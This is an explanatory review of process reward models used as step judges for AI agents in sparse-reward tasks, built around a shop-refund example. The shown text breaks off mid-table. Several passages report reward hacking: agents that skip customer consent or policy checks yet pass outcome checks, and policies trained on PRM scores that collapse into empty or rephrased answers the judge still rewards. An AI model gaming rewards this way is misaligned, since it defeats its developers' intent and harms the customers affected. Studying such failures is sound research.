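# The reliability of process reward models as step judges in tasks without dense rewards

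## Why agents are given learned step scores

A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores each step of an AI system's work rather than only the result. Researchers first built PRMs to score the lines of mathematical solutions, and now also apply them to agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools, web pages or a computer. Most agent tasks give no feedback until the end, and some give none at all, so judgements of individual steps have to come from elsewhere. A learned model can score every step at low cost, but when a task gives no feedback along the way, there is also nothing to check those scores against.

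### A refund in five steps

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to cancel one item of an order and get the money back. An agent handles the request as follows:

1. It looks up the order.
2. It reads the refund policy.
3. It confirms with the customer which item to cancel.
4. It cancels the item.
5. It issues the refund.

A step is one action together with the observation that follows it, such as a lookup and the order record it returns. The whole sequence of steps is a trajectory, and the task plus all steps up to some point is a prefix. The policy is the rule that picks the next action, and for the agents discussed here it is the language model. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as the search for a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. A rollout is one run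 of the policy from a given point to the end of the task. Rollouts from the same point can end differently because the policy samples its words at random and the customer's replies vary.

Researchers test agents on tasks like this one. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop with 500 users, 1,000 orders and a written policy, and had a language model play the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. A test of whether the finished task succeeded is called an outcome check. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) includes a scenario in which a user wants a refund for part of an order, and its checks also cover side effects, such as changes to an unrelated customer or item.

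Feedback that arrives only at the end is called sparse reward. For an agent that takes $T$ steps, *AdaStep* (2026) sets the reward $r_t$ to 0 for every step before the last, and $r_T$ to 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. The refund agent therefore gets four zeros and then a 0 or 1.

Many video games, by contrast, have dense rewards. Ms. Pac-Man shows a new score every time the player eats a pellet. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists it as a dense-reward game and Montezuma's Revenge as a sparse one. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) withheld the score of three Atari games until the end of play. The best way to play stayed the same, but all four learning algorithms they tried ended up with 2 points in Breakout and −23 in Tennis, which means losing nearly every point. They then added a reward from a language model that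 used the game's manual to answer yes or no to whether the player should hit a given object. Tennis scores rose to between −6 and 0. When the normal running score was restored, the added reward made learning faster but did not raise the final score.

### Which step was to blame?

Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy at step 2 and refunds too much at step 5. Steps 1, 3 and 4 were fine, but the outcome check returns only a 0, which doesn't show which steps were wrong. Working out which steps caused the final success or failure is called credit assignment, a problem that Pignatelli and colleagues trace to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

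The common way to train agents today, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), largely avoids judging individual steps. It runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the results. Suppose one of four rollouts of the refund task succeeds. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful rollout gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. GRPO assigns that value to every step of the rollout, so a well-phrased confirmation in a failed rollout gets the same −0.58 as the step that misread the refund policy. If all four rollouts fail, every value is zero, and as *My FAULT* (2026) points out, a group with identical outcomes provides no training signal from the outcome.

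Much of this misplaced credit cancels out across runs. If all four runs open with the same order lookup, its four values sum to zero, so the lookup is not penalized overall. Steps that differ between runs by chance do receive undeserved credit and blame, but with enough rollouts these mostly cancel too. The outcome reward is therefore more noisy than wrong, and offsetting the noise takes more rollouts as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). If a single wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a run of that length fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

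More rollouts don't close a second gap. The confirmation at step 3 leaves no trace in the database, so an agent that skips it and happens to cancel the right item passes the check every time. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, where an agent can earn full reward after issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent. Catching the skipped confirmation requires a person or an automated judge to examine the step itself.

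### Outcome models, process models and prompted judges

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole trajectory. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, given the task and the steps before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the two as $r = R(p, \tau)$ and $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$, where $p$ is the problem, $\tau$ the full trajectory and $\tau_i$ its $i$-th step. An ORM differs from an outcome check, which tests the finished task, because the ORM only predicts the result of that test and can be wrong.

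Both kinds of model learn from labelled examples. A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade each step. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes one such system for software engineering, SWE-PRM, which uses proprietary models without further training. "Step judge" covers both the trained PRM and the prompted model. In practice the two overlap. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that output only a number from PRMs that write a critique of the step before scoring it, and the second kind works much like a prompted judge with extra training.

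### Four uses of a step score

The simplest use of step scores is to choose among finished attempts. The agent makes N attempts, the judge scores their steps, and the developer keeps the attempt with the best score. This requires reducing each attempt's step scores to one number. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the score of the final step, while other researchers multiply the scores of all steps. For the refund task, the agent also needs a copy of the shop to practise in, because N finished attempts on the live system could issue N refunds.

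Step scores can also guide a search during an attempt. In Xi and colleagues' version of beam search, the policy generates M possible actions from each partial trajectory, the PRM scores them all, and the search keeps only the N best for the next round. This ends a bad branch before the agent takes many more steps along it.

In reinforcement learning, the step scores serve as rewards, either alone or added to the outcome reward. The refund agent would then get a reward after each of its five actions, much as a player of Ms. Pac-Man does.

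The remaining use is labelling preference pairs. After step 2, the policy might propose confirming the item with the customer or cancelling it immediately. The judge scores both, and the higher-scoring option goes into the training data as the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can then train the policy on many such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

A judge's mistake during selection or search leads to one bad choice, because these methods don't change the policy. Reinforcement learning and preference training use the judge's scores to update the policy, so a mistake can make it repeat the bad choice.

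### Early results in mathematics

Researchers first compared grading results with grading steps in school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model on final-answer correctness alone and another to imitate full solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Some correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One solution, for example, reached the right number of face masks, 12, by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Such errors seemed more common under outcome training, where 19.8% of solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% under imitation, though the raters disagreed enough that the two ranges overlap.

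More surprisingly, an outcome reward model (ORM) trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier to learn than solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result might not carry over to other fields, since in mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Their concern applies to a customer-service agent that skips the confirmation and still passes.

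Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, reported that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on these labels chose one of many attempts at each test problem. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM.

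The large PRM and ORM were trained on quite different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of supervision varied. Process supervision again did better, although the step labels came from the large PRM and not from people. They attributed the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result to scale, since a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. They attributed the advantage of process supervision to credit assignment, because a PRM's labels show where a failed solution went wrong, while an ORM has to infer it.

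Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to select among solutions. They deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their paper is not evidence that training against step scores works, although people sometimes cite it that way. They also said it was unknown how far the finding would extend beyond mathematics.

### The argument and its premises

The case for training agents on learned step scores comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

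- P1: The final outcome carries too little information about single steps.
- P2: The judge's scores track the true value of steps in the situations the policy meets.
- P3: The scores still track that value once the policy has trained on them.
- Conclusion: Training on the scores improves real results.

The evidence for these premises varies widely in quality, and P1 has the best support. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories as correct, neutral or wrong. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, 47.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Copying the final result onto every step would therefore mislabel almost half the steps of a failed run, even under a strict rule that also marks a step as wrong if it depends on an uncorrected earlier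 mistake. The figure varies a lot by task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, only 25.5% of the steps in failed runs were correct, so a failed outcome is a much better guide to the steps there. P1 is also a matter of degree, because outcome rewards do train capable models. Zhang calls spreading one reward over a whole trajectory a crude approximation that still works for shorter trajectories.

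Most of the favorable evidence for P2 comes from mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a step judge, built on a model with only 4 billion parameters, that scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution. Agent steps are harder to grade even in principle. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button. The click was a poor choice, but it did hardly any damage. Other actions can't be undone. Fan and colleagues mention deleting files and sending emails in error, and issuing a refund is another example.

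Even a skilled judge may also lack the information needed to score a step. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes can leave open whether a step helped or hurt. For example, suppose a setting that never appears in the transcript decides whether the agent looks up an order by its number or by the customer's email address, and every run succeeds. The transcripts would be the same whether the runs that used the number would have failed with the email address, or the runs that used the email address would have failed with the number. Zhang therefore treats the scores of PRMs and other judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues or takes a different step.

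The argument looks weakest at P3. A judge's high accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories does not establish P3, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of output absent from the judge's training data. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model whose only reward came from a PRM trained on human step labels collapsed after about 30 rounds into empty or near-empty answers, which the PRM still rated highly. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs are often better than ORMs for selection and search, but they judge the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

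## What a step score measures: correctness, chance of success, or progress

Premise P2 assumes that each step has a true value for the judge to estimate. Researchers use the name "process reward" for at least three such values: whether the step contains an error, how likely the task is to succeed after the step, and how much the step changed that likelihood. A judge can predict one of these well and the others poorly, so an accuracy figure for a PRM means little unless the reader knows which one the test measured.

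### Three definitions

Let $x$ be the task, $s_t$ the $t$-th step and $s_{1:t}$ all steps up to and including it.

A step $s_t$ is correct ($c_t = 1$) if it is free of error, given the task and the earlier steps, and incorrect ($c_t = 0$) otherwise. A PRM that scores correctness outputs $r_t = \Pr(c_t = 1 \mid x, s_{1:t})$. This probability reflects the model's uncertainty about a fixed value, because nothing that happens later can change $c_t$.

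Success probability looks ahead:

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{task succeeds} \mid x, s_{1:t}, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that takes the remaining steps. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines step quality this way for problems with a known answer. The value depends on $\pi$, so the same half-finished refund might have a $q_t$ of 0.9 with a strong agent and 0.2 with a weak one.

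Progress is the change in the chance of success across a step, $A_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 has a success probability of 0.7 and a progress of +0.3. If the next step leaves the chance at 0.7, its success probability is again 0.7 but its progress is 0. Progress is closely related to the advantage in reinforcement learning, and the two are equal when an action fully determines what happens next, as in a written solution. In the refund task, a step includes the customer's reply, so the agent also gets credit for a helpful customer.

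The progress scores over a whole attempt sum to $q_T - q_0$, where $q_T$ is 1 or 0 once the task has ended. They therefore divide the final result among the steps.

In practice the definitions overlap. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake, which could be a false statement (correctness) or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer (whether success is still possible). Lightman and colleagues told labellers to reserve the positive label for correct steps that also moved the solution forward, but then counted neutral steps as positive too. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work never defined correctness formally, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. By this definition, every step of a successful attempt is correct, even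 a step that worked only by luck.

### Five hard cases

The refund task shows how far the three scores can diverge. The probabilities below are illustrative, and success means passing the shop's database check.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success, before → after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the wrong return period, then corrects it two steps later | No | 0.70 → 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Reads the policy correctly, but the agent is too weak to work out the refund | Yes | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 |
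| Searches by email and finds no order, which rules out one account | Yes | 0.50 → 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Cancels the whole order, which nobody can undo | No | 0.80 → 0.00 | −0.80 |
| Cancels the right item without checking the policy | No | 0.70 → 0.95 | +0.25 |

The wrong assumption and the cancelled order both get a correctness score of 0, although the first hardly lowers the agent's chance of success and the second ends the task. A progress score separates them clearly. But the wrong assumption does so little harm because this particular agent usually catches its own mistakes. With an agent that never rereads the policy, the chance of success would fall much further. Correctness labels must not depend on such recoveries, so *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether a step is right even if the reasoning after it reaches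 the correct answer.

In the reverse case, the weak agent reads the policy correctly, but the step scores 0.05 for chance of success and 0 for progress because the agent usually fails at the arithmetic later. A stronger agent starting from the same prefix might succeed 95% of the time.

The empty search result is easy to undervalue. A correctness score can't distinguish it from a pointless repeat of an earlier lookup, since neither contains an error. A progress score can, if the judge accounts for what the empty result rules out. Xi and colleagues argue for scoring progress as well as success probability, using a similar example in which a web agent must leave the page it wants to comment on and log in first. By the definitions above, though, an accurate $q_t$ would not fall when the agent opens the login page, because logging in is necessary for success. The example is better evidence against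 judges that estimate the chance of success by distance from the target page.

In the last row, the success-probability and progress scores both reward the agent for skipping the policy check. Both forecasts are accurate, because the database check doesn't cover the omission. Only a correctness score that accounts for the shop's rules penalizes the step.

### Labels that stop at the first error

Most correctness labelling in mathematics assesses steps only up to the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there because finding the first mistake takes about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and because it kept their comparison with outcome supervision simple. Uesato and colleagues marked every later step incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* adds in a footnote that the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after an error. If a solver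 writes that 3 × 4 = 14 and then adds 1 to get 15, the addition is sound but the result is wrong.

The convention suits proofs, where one invalid step is enough to sink the conclusion. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the principle as an equivalence: a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is. A single number, the position $j$ of the first error, then describes the whole solution, and the PRM's step scores give its probability:

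$$\Pr(\text{first error at } j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability of no error is about 0.22.

Even in proofs, people can disagree about where the first error is. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels that mark the first step lacking a justification. The labels are derived from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The benchmark ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so it can accept a true but unjustified step that the Lean-derived labels mark as an error. As training went on, the number of flags the verifier placed before the benchmark's reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in labeling, but has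 not tested that explanation directly.

Agents that recover from mistakes are harder to score. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three public PRMs on two sets of mathematical solutions, all with correct final answers. One set contained no wrong steps, while the other contained mistakes that the solver later repaired. The best PRM's accuracy at classifying the solutions as correct fell from 98% on the clean set to 88% on the repaired one, and the other two fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data in which everything after the first error is labelled wrong. Part of the drop may be a matter of definition, since the repaired solutions do contain wrong steps, which a strict measure of correctness should penalise.

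To fix this, they label a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Fan and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents, and also stop penalizing steps once the agent moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on the mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise allows several separate errors in one protocol and doesn't assume that an early error makes every later step wrong.

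Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the model itself. For each step, their PRM estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes reasoning that was not. The probability $p_t$ that the current reasoning is valid follows from the previous one:

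$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose the refund agent starts at $p = 1$ and misreads the policy, a step with break probability $\alpha = 0.8$. Validity drops to 0.2. The next step has $\alpha = 0.05$ and repair probability $\beta = 0.1$, which raises validity to 0.27. The agent then rereads the policy, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and validity rises to 0.91. If repair were impossible, as the first-error convention assumes, validity after these three steps would be 0.18.

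On mathematical problems, this PRM beat a widely used PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. But its score describes the current state of the reasoning, so a high score after an error is corrected doesn't mean that the earlier step was right. An agent's mistakes can also have effects that remain after it corrects its reasoning. For example, rereading the refund policy corrects an agent's false belief but doesn't recover a refund it has already sent.

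### Rewarding progress

Success probability and progress rank the options at a single prefix in the same order, because progress is each option's success probability minus the same $q_{t-1}$. Both scores therefore give the same preference pair, as long as they are accurate and refer to the same policy.

Chance of success and progress can rank steps differently when a search compares steps from different prefixes. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a beam search that keeps only two partial solutions. One candidate step comes from a promising prefix and lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another comes from a weaker prefix and raises it by 0.20. Ranking by chance of success keeps the harmful step, because its prefix was already strong, and discards the helpful one.

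The difference is larger when an agent collects step scores as rewards. Suppose the refund agent has a 0.9 chance of success and repeats the order details to the customer. The agent receives another 0.9 for each repetition if the reward is its probability of success, but nothing if the reward is progress, because repeating the details doesn't change that probability. Setlur and colleagues saw this failure when they used a strong policy's probability of success as the reward. The trained model only rephrased the question and never solved it.

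Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove two theorems that distinguish advantage from success probability as a step reward. If the reward for each step is its advantage under some fixed policy $\mu$, the expected total equals the performance of the trained policy minus that of $\mu$. The performance of $\mu$ is a constant, so the best policy is the same whichever $\mu$ the developer picks. For success probability, they construct a counterexample in which the policy that collects the most reward scores at least 1/3 below the best possible result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem for advantages allows some error in the estimates, but its guarantee weakens as tasks get longer and as the trained policy reaches situations that the estimates cover poorly, and agent tasks have both problems.

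Although any $\mu$ preserves the best policy, some choices help an agent learn much faster than others. Setlur and colleagues call $\mu$ the prover and argue that it should differ from the policy being trained. The policy's own progress adds nothing, because standard training already computes advantages from the outcome reward. A prover that nearly always fails, or one that can succeed from anywhere, gives every step a progress near 0.

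Their preferred provers make $K$ attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose the policy would succeed 10% of the time from one possible next step and 30% from another. With $K = 4$, these chances rise to 34% and 76%, and the gap widens from 20 points to 42. With $K = 32$, they rise to 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, $K = 4$ beat both 2 and 32. A prover can be weaker than the policy it helps. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter model worked better as the prover than the policy itself. But the prover must not rank steps in nearly the opposite order to the policy, or the two signals conflict.

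On competition mathematics, search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, the progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM alone and needed about a fifth to a sixth of the samples. Setlur and colleagues always combined progress with a score for the outcome, so these gains don't show that progress alone is enough.

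### From step scores to a trajectory score

How best to combine an attempt's step scores into one number depends on what the scores mean.

For correctness, the natural choice is the product of the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues used as the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises length. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and fifty give 0.36, so a careful agent that takes many small steps can score lower than a hasty one. The minimum avoids this, since fifty steps at 0.98 still score 0.98, but it doesn't distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from one with five. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, selecting by the minimum instead of the product lowered the share of problems solved by only 0.6 percentage points.

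Taking the product or the minimum makes little sense for success probabilities. Suppose the refund agent's chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and finally 0.95. The product is 0.23, because it counts the same risks repeatedly, and the minimum of 0.5 only reflects how uncertain the task looked early on. The last score already takes the whole attempt into account. Consistent with this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout results, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements of correctness. Progress scores should be summed. For attempts at the same task, the sum gives the same ranking as the last success probability, because all the attempts start from the same $q_0$.

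Li and colleagues score each attempt by the mean of its steps' success probabilities. This mean is not itself the probability of any event, but it works as a selection rule. When they used ordinary PRMs to pick the attempt with the highest mean out of 16, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 7.8 points over a single attempt for three of the four base models. Those were reasoning benchmarks, where a bad step does no damage outside the text. The mean is riskier for an agent, because nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0 still average about 0.90, and the step at 0 could be one that wrongly cancels an order.

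### Should a PRM forecast?

Zhang and colleagues want PRMs to judge whether each step is correct and leave predicting the chance of success to a separate value model. In their view, a step is either correct or not, whereas its chance of success also depends on the model that finishes the solution. If that model often makes mistakes, a correct step may get a label of 0.6, and a PRM trained on many such labels becomes worse at telling good steps from bad. Uesato and colleagues add a safety argument. An answer check easily filters out wrong answers, but it misses faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

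Setlur and colleagues argue instead that a step reward exists to raise the final success rate. They say a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution, so penalising incorrect steps could stop it from finding the answer. Xi and colleagues go further, claiming that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. That seems too strong. Some actions are plainly wrong, such as cancelling the whole order, and Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on nearly nine in ten agent steps.

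Much of the disagreement depends on whether the outcome check covers everything the developer cares about. In competition mathematics it nearly does if only the answer matters, and the theorems and experiments there support scoring progress. The refund check doesn't cover everything. Jia and colleagues' guarantee preserves the best policy for the reward as written, so if that reward ignores the shop's rules, the best policy may ignore them too. Progress rewards would then help the agent learn to skip the policy check, so a developer who cares about the rules also needs a correctness score for them.

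Estimating $q_t$ by running the agent to the end and recording how often it succeeds also requires a way to check the outcome. Without one, the developer must either judge steps for correctness or rely on a model's guess about what success would look like.

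## How step labels are made and the model is trained

To train a PRM, a developer needs many steps, each with a target score, or label. The labels can come from people, from rollouts tested by an outcome check, from a prompted language model, or partly from the PRM's own earlier estimates. Labels from each source have their own kind of error, which the PRM learns too.

### Human labels

For PRM800K, the set of human step labels behind the early OpenAI results, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers one mathematical solution at a time. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative. They were given the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They weren't given a reference solution, because it might have led them to favour one route to the answer. To qualify, each labeller graded 30 test questions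 and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time.

A PRM learns little from solutions with obvious errors, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions for labelling that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM. They retrained the PRM between rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM in place of the labellers, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Selecting this way also skewed the labelled data toward wrong answers. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

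People also disagree about where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in solutions written by 12 language models. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. About 30% of solutions were discarded because no three annotators chose the same step. Among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators were unanimous on only about half of the flawed olympiad-level ones, compared with 96% of the correct grade-school ones. Human labels are therefore least certain on hard problems, where developers most want them.

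### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. They cut a solution off after step $t$, had a language model called the completer write $N$ continuations from that point, and compared each final answer with the known one. If $K$ of the $N$ continuations are right, the step gets one of two Monte Carlo labels:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } K \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0\end{cases}$$

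Suppose the refund agent has just read the policy, and three of eight runs from that point end with the correct database. The soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions using $N = 8$ and a completer of 7 billion parameters. They trained a PRM on the hard labels and used it to choose among 256 attempts by a 67-billion-parameter model at each competition problem. The PRM chose correctly 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for a majority vote. The gain is modest, but the labelling required only computing time, with nobody reading the steps.

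The soft label estimates $q_t$, the chance that the completer succeeds from this prefix, while the hard label estimates the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, $1-(1-q_t)^N$. The same formula applies to Setlur and colleagues' provers, which make several attempts and keep the best.

### From labels to scores

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model, which computes a vector of numbers at every token and uses it to predict the next token. The PRM computes a step's score from the vector at the step's last token. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small linear layers that output a single number. Wang and colleagues kept the prediction layer and trained it to predict one of two special tokens, one for steps that have potential and one for steps that have none. The score is the probability of the first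 token. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* also uses special tokens, on the grounds that this disturbs less of what the model learned in its original training. Either design scores every step in one pass over a trajectory, and no step's score depends on the text after it.

Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy between its scores $r_t$ and the labels $y_t$:

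$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

Under cross-entropy loss, a step labeled 1 adds 0.11 to the loss if the model scores it 0.9, and 2.30 if the model scores it 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

Over many similar prefixes, both losses are lowest when the score equals the average label. If half of the prefixes happen to get a soft label of 0.375 and the other half 0.625, the PRM learns 0.5, and the random errors cancel. Labels that are consistently too high or too low shift the average, so the PRM learns that error.

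If the completer succeeds from a prefix 20% of the time, the average hard label with $N = 8$ is 0.83, so a PRM trained on hard labels will output about 0.83 for that prefix if it fits its data well.

### Sampling noise

With eight rollouts, the two kinds of label behave as follows:

| Chance of success $q_t$ | Hard label is positive | Standard deviation of soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.08 |
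| 0.20 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.18 |

A soft label from eight rollouts is rather coarse. If the true value is 0.5, labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common, and halving the standard deviation takes 32 rollouts. A PRM can also learn from the counts themselves, so that four successes in eight carry more weight than one in two.

As the number of rollouts $N$ grows, every step that leaves any chance of success ends up with a positive hard label. A prefix with a 5% chance of success gets a positive label 34% of the time with 8 rollouts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

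One large training set for PRMs that judge reasoning about images has 3.17 million steps with 16 continuations each. A step counts as correct if any continuation succeeds, and under this rule only 3.57% of the steps count as wrong. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, argue that many steps with only one or two successes are wrong, and that the completer happened to recover from them. They compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data, with similar shares of wrong steps. The PRM trained on the subset with the lowest success rates was worse than the one trained on a subset rich in solutions that mix right and wrong steps, where the positive labels were more reliable.

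They also offer a simple model of the damage. Let $p$ be the true probability that a step is correct, and suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$. The average squared size of the training update is then proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,p(1-p) + \eta$$

Without label noise, updates are largest for steps that are hard to judge, with $p$ near 0.5. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, the first term vanishes, and updates are as large for clear-cut steps as for informative ones. Li, Huang and colleagues matched the result of training on the full set by using only 10% of it, choosing solutions with mixed labels and reliable positives.

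### Bias

With a million rollouts per step, the soft label would equal $q_t$ almost exactly, but it could still be wrong about the step.

A misreading of the refund policy gets a label of 1 if a strong completer always repairs it, and a correct reading gets a label of 0 if a weak completer always gets the arithmetic wrong. More rollouts make these labels more precise but not more accurate. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the PRM is for, because $K/N$ is an unbiased estimate of the completer's own chance of success but a biased estimate of the step's correctness or of another agent's chance of success.

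*Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found a large gap regardless of the number of rollouts or the model completing the solutions. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model matched the human labels on 63% of steps, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter math model matched on 66%. A better completer fails less often after a correct step, but it also reaches the right answer more often after an incorrect one.

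*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of labeling error on the ProcessBench solutions, where the true position of the first mistake is known. The rollouts place the first mistake at the first step from which all eight of the completer's continuations fail. This label comes too early if the completer is too weak for the problem. It comes too late if the completer can correct the original mistake and fails only after more mistakes have accumulated. To tell which error is likely, *SCAN* measured how often the completer solves each problem from scratch, which the paper calls the completer's self-confidence. Early labels were concentrated on problems where self-confidence was low. For the stronger of the two completers the paper describes in detail, late labels were concentrated on problems where it was high.

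### Labels from a prompted model

A developer can also use a capable language model to judge whether each step is correct. This takes no rollouts and, in principle, no known answer. Because the model judges the step itself, its labels don't depend on what a completer does later. But it tends to misjudge similar steps in the same way, and such errors don't average out in training.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources directly by training separate PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on human labels from PRM800K, labels from a prompted 72-billion-parameter model, and hard Monte Carlo labels from eight rollouts. They tested the PRMs in two ways.

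The first test was ProcessBench, whose 3,400 solutions come from four sets of problems: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the PRM must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions it passes, its score is

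$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A judge that passes everything or always finds fault gets 0. The second test was best-of-8 selection, in which the PRM picks one of eight attempts and is scored only on whether that attempt's final answer is correct. Its figures are averages over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
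|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264k | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Prompted model | 860k | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
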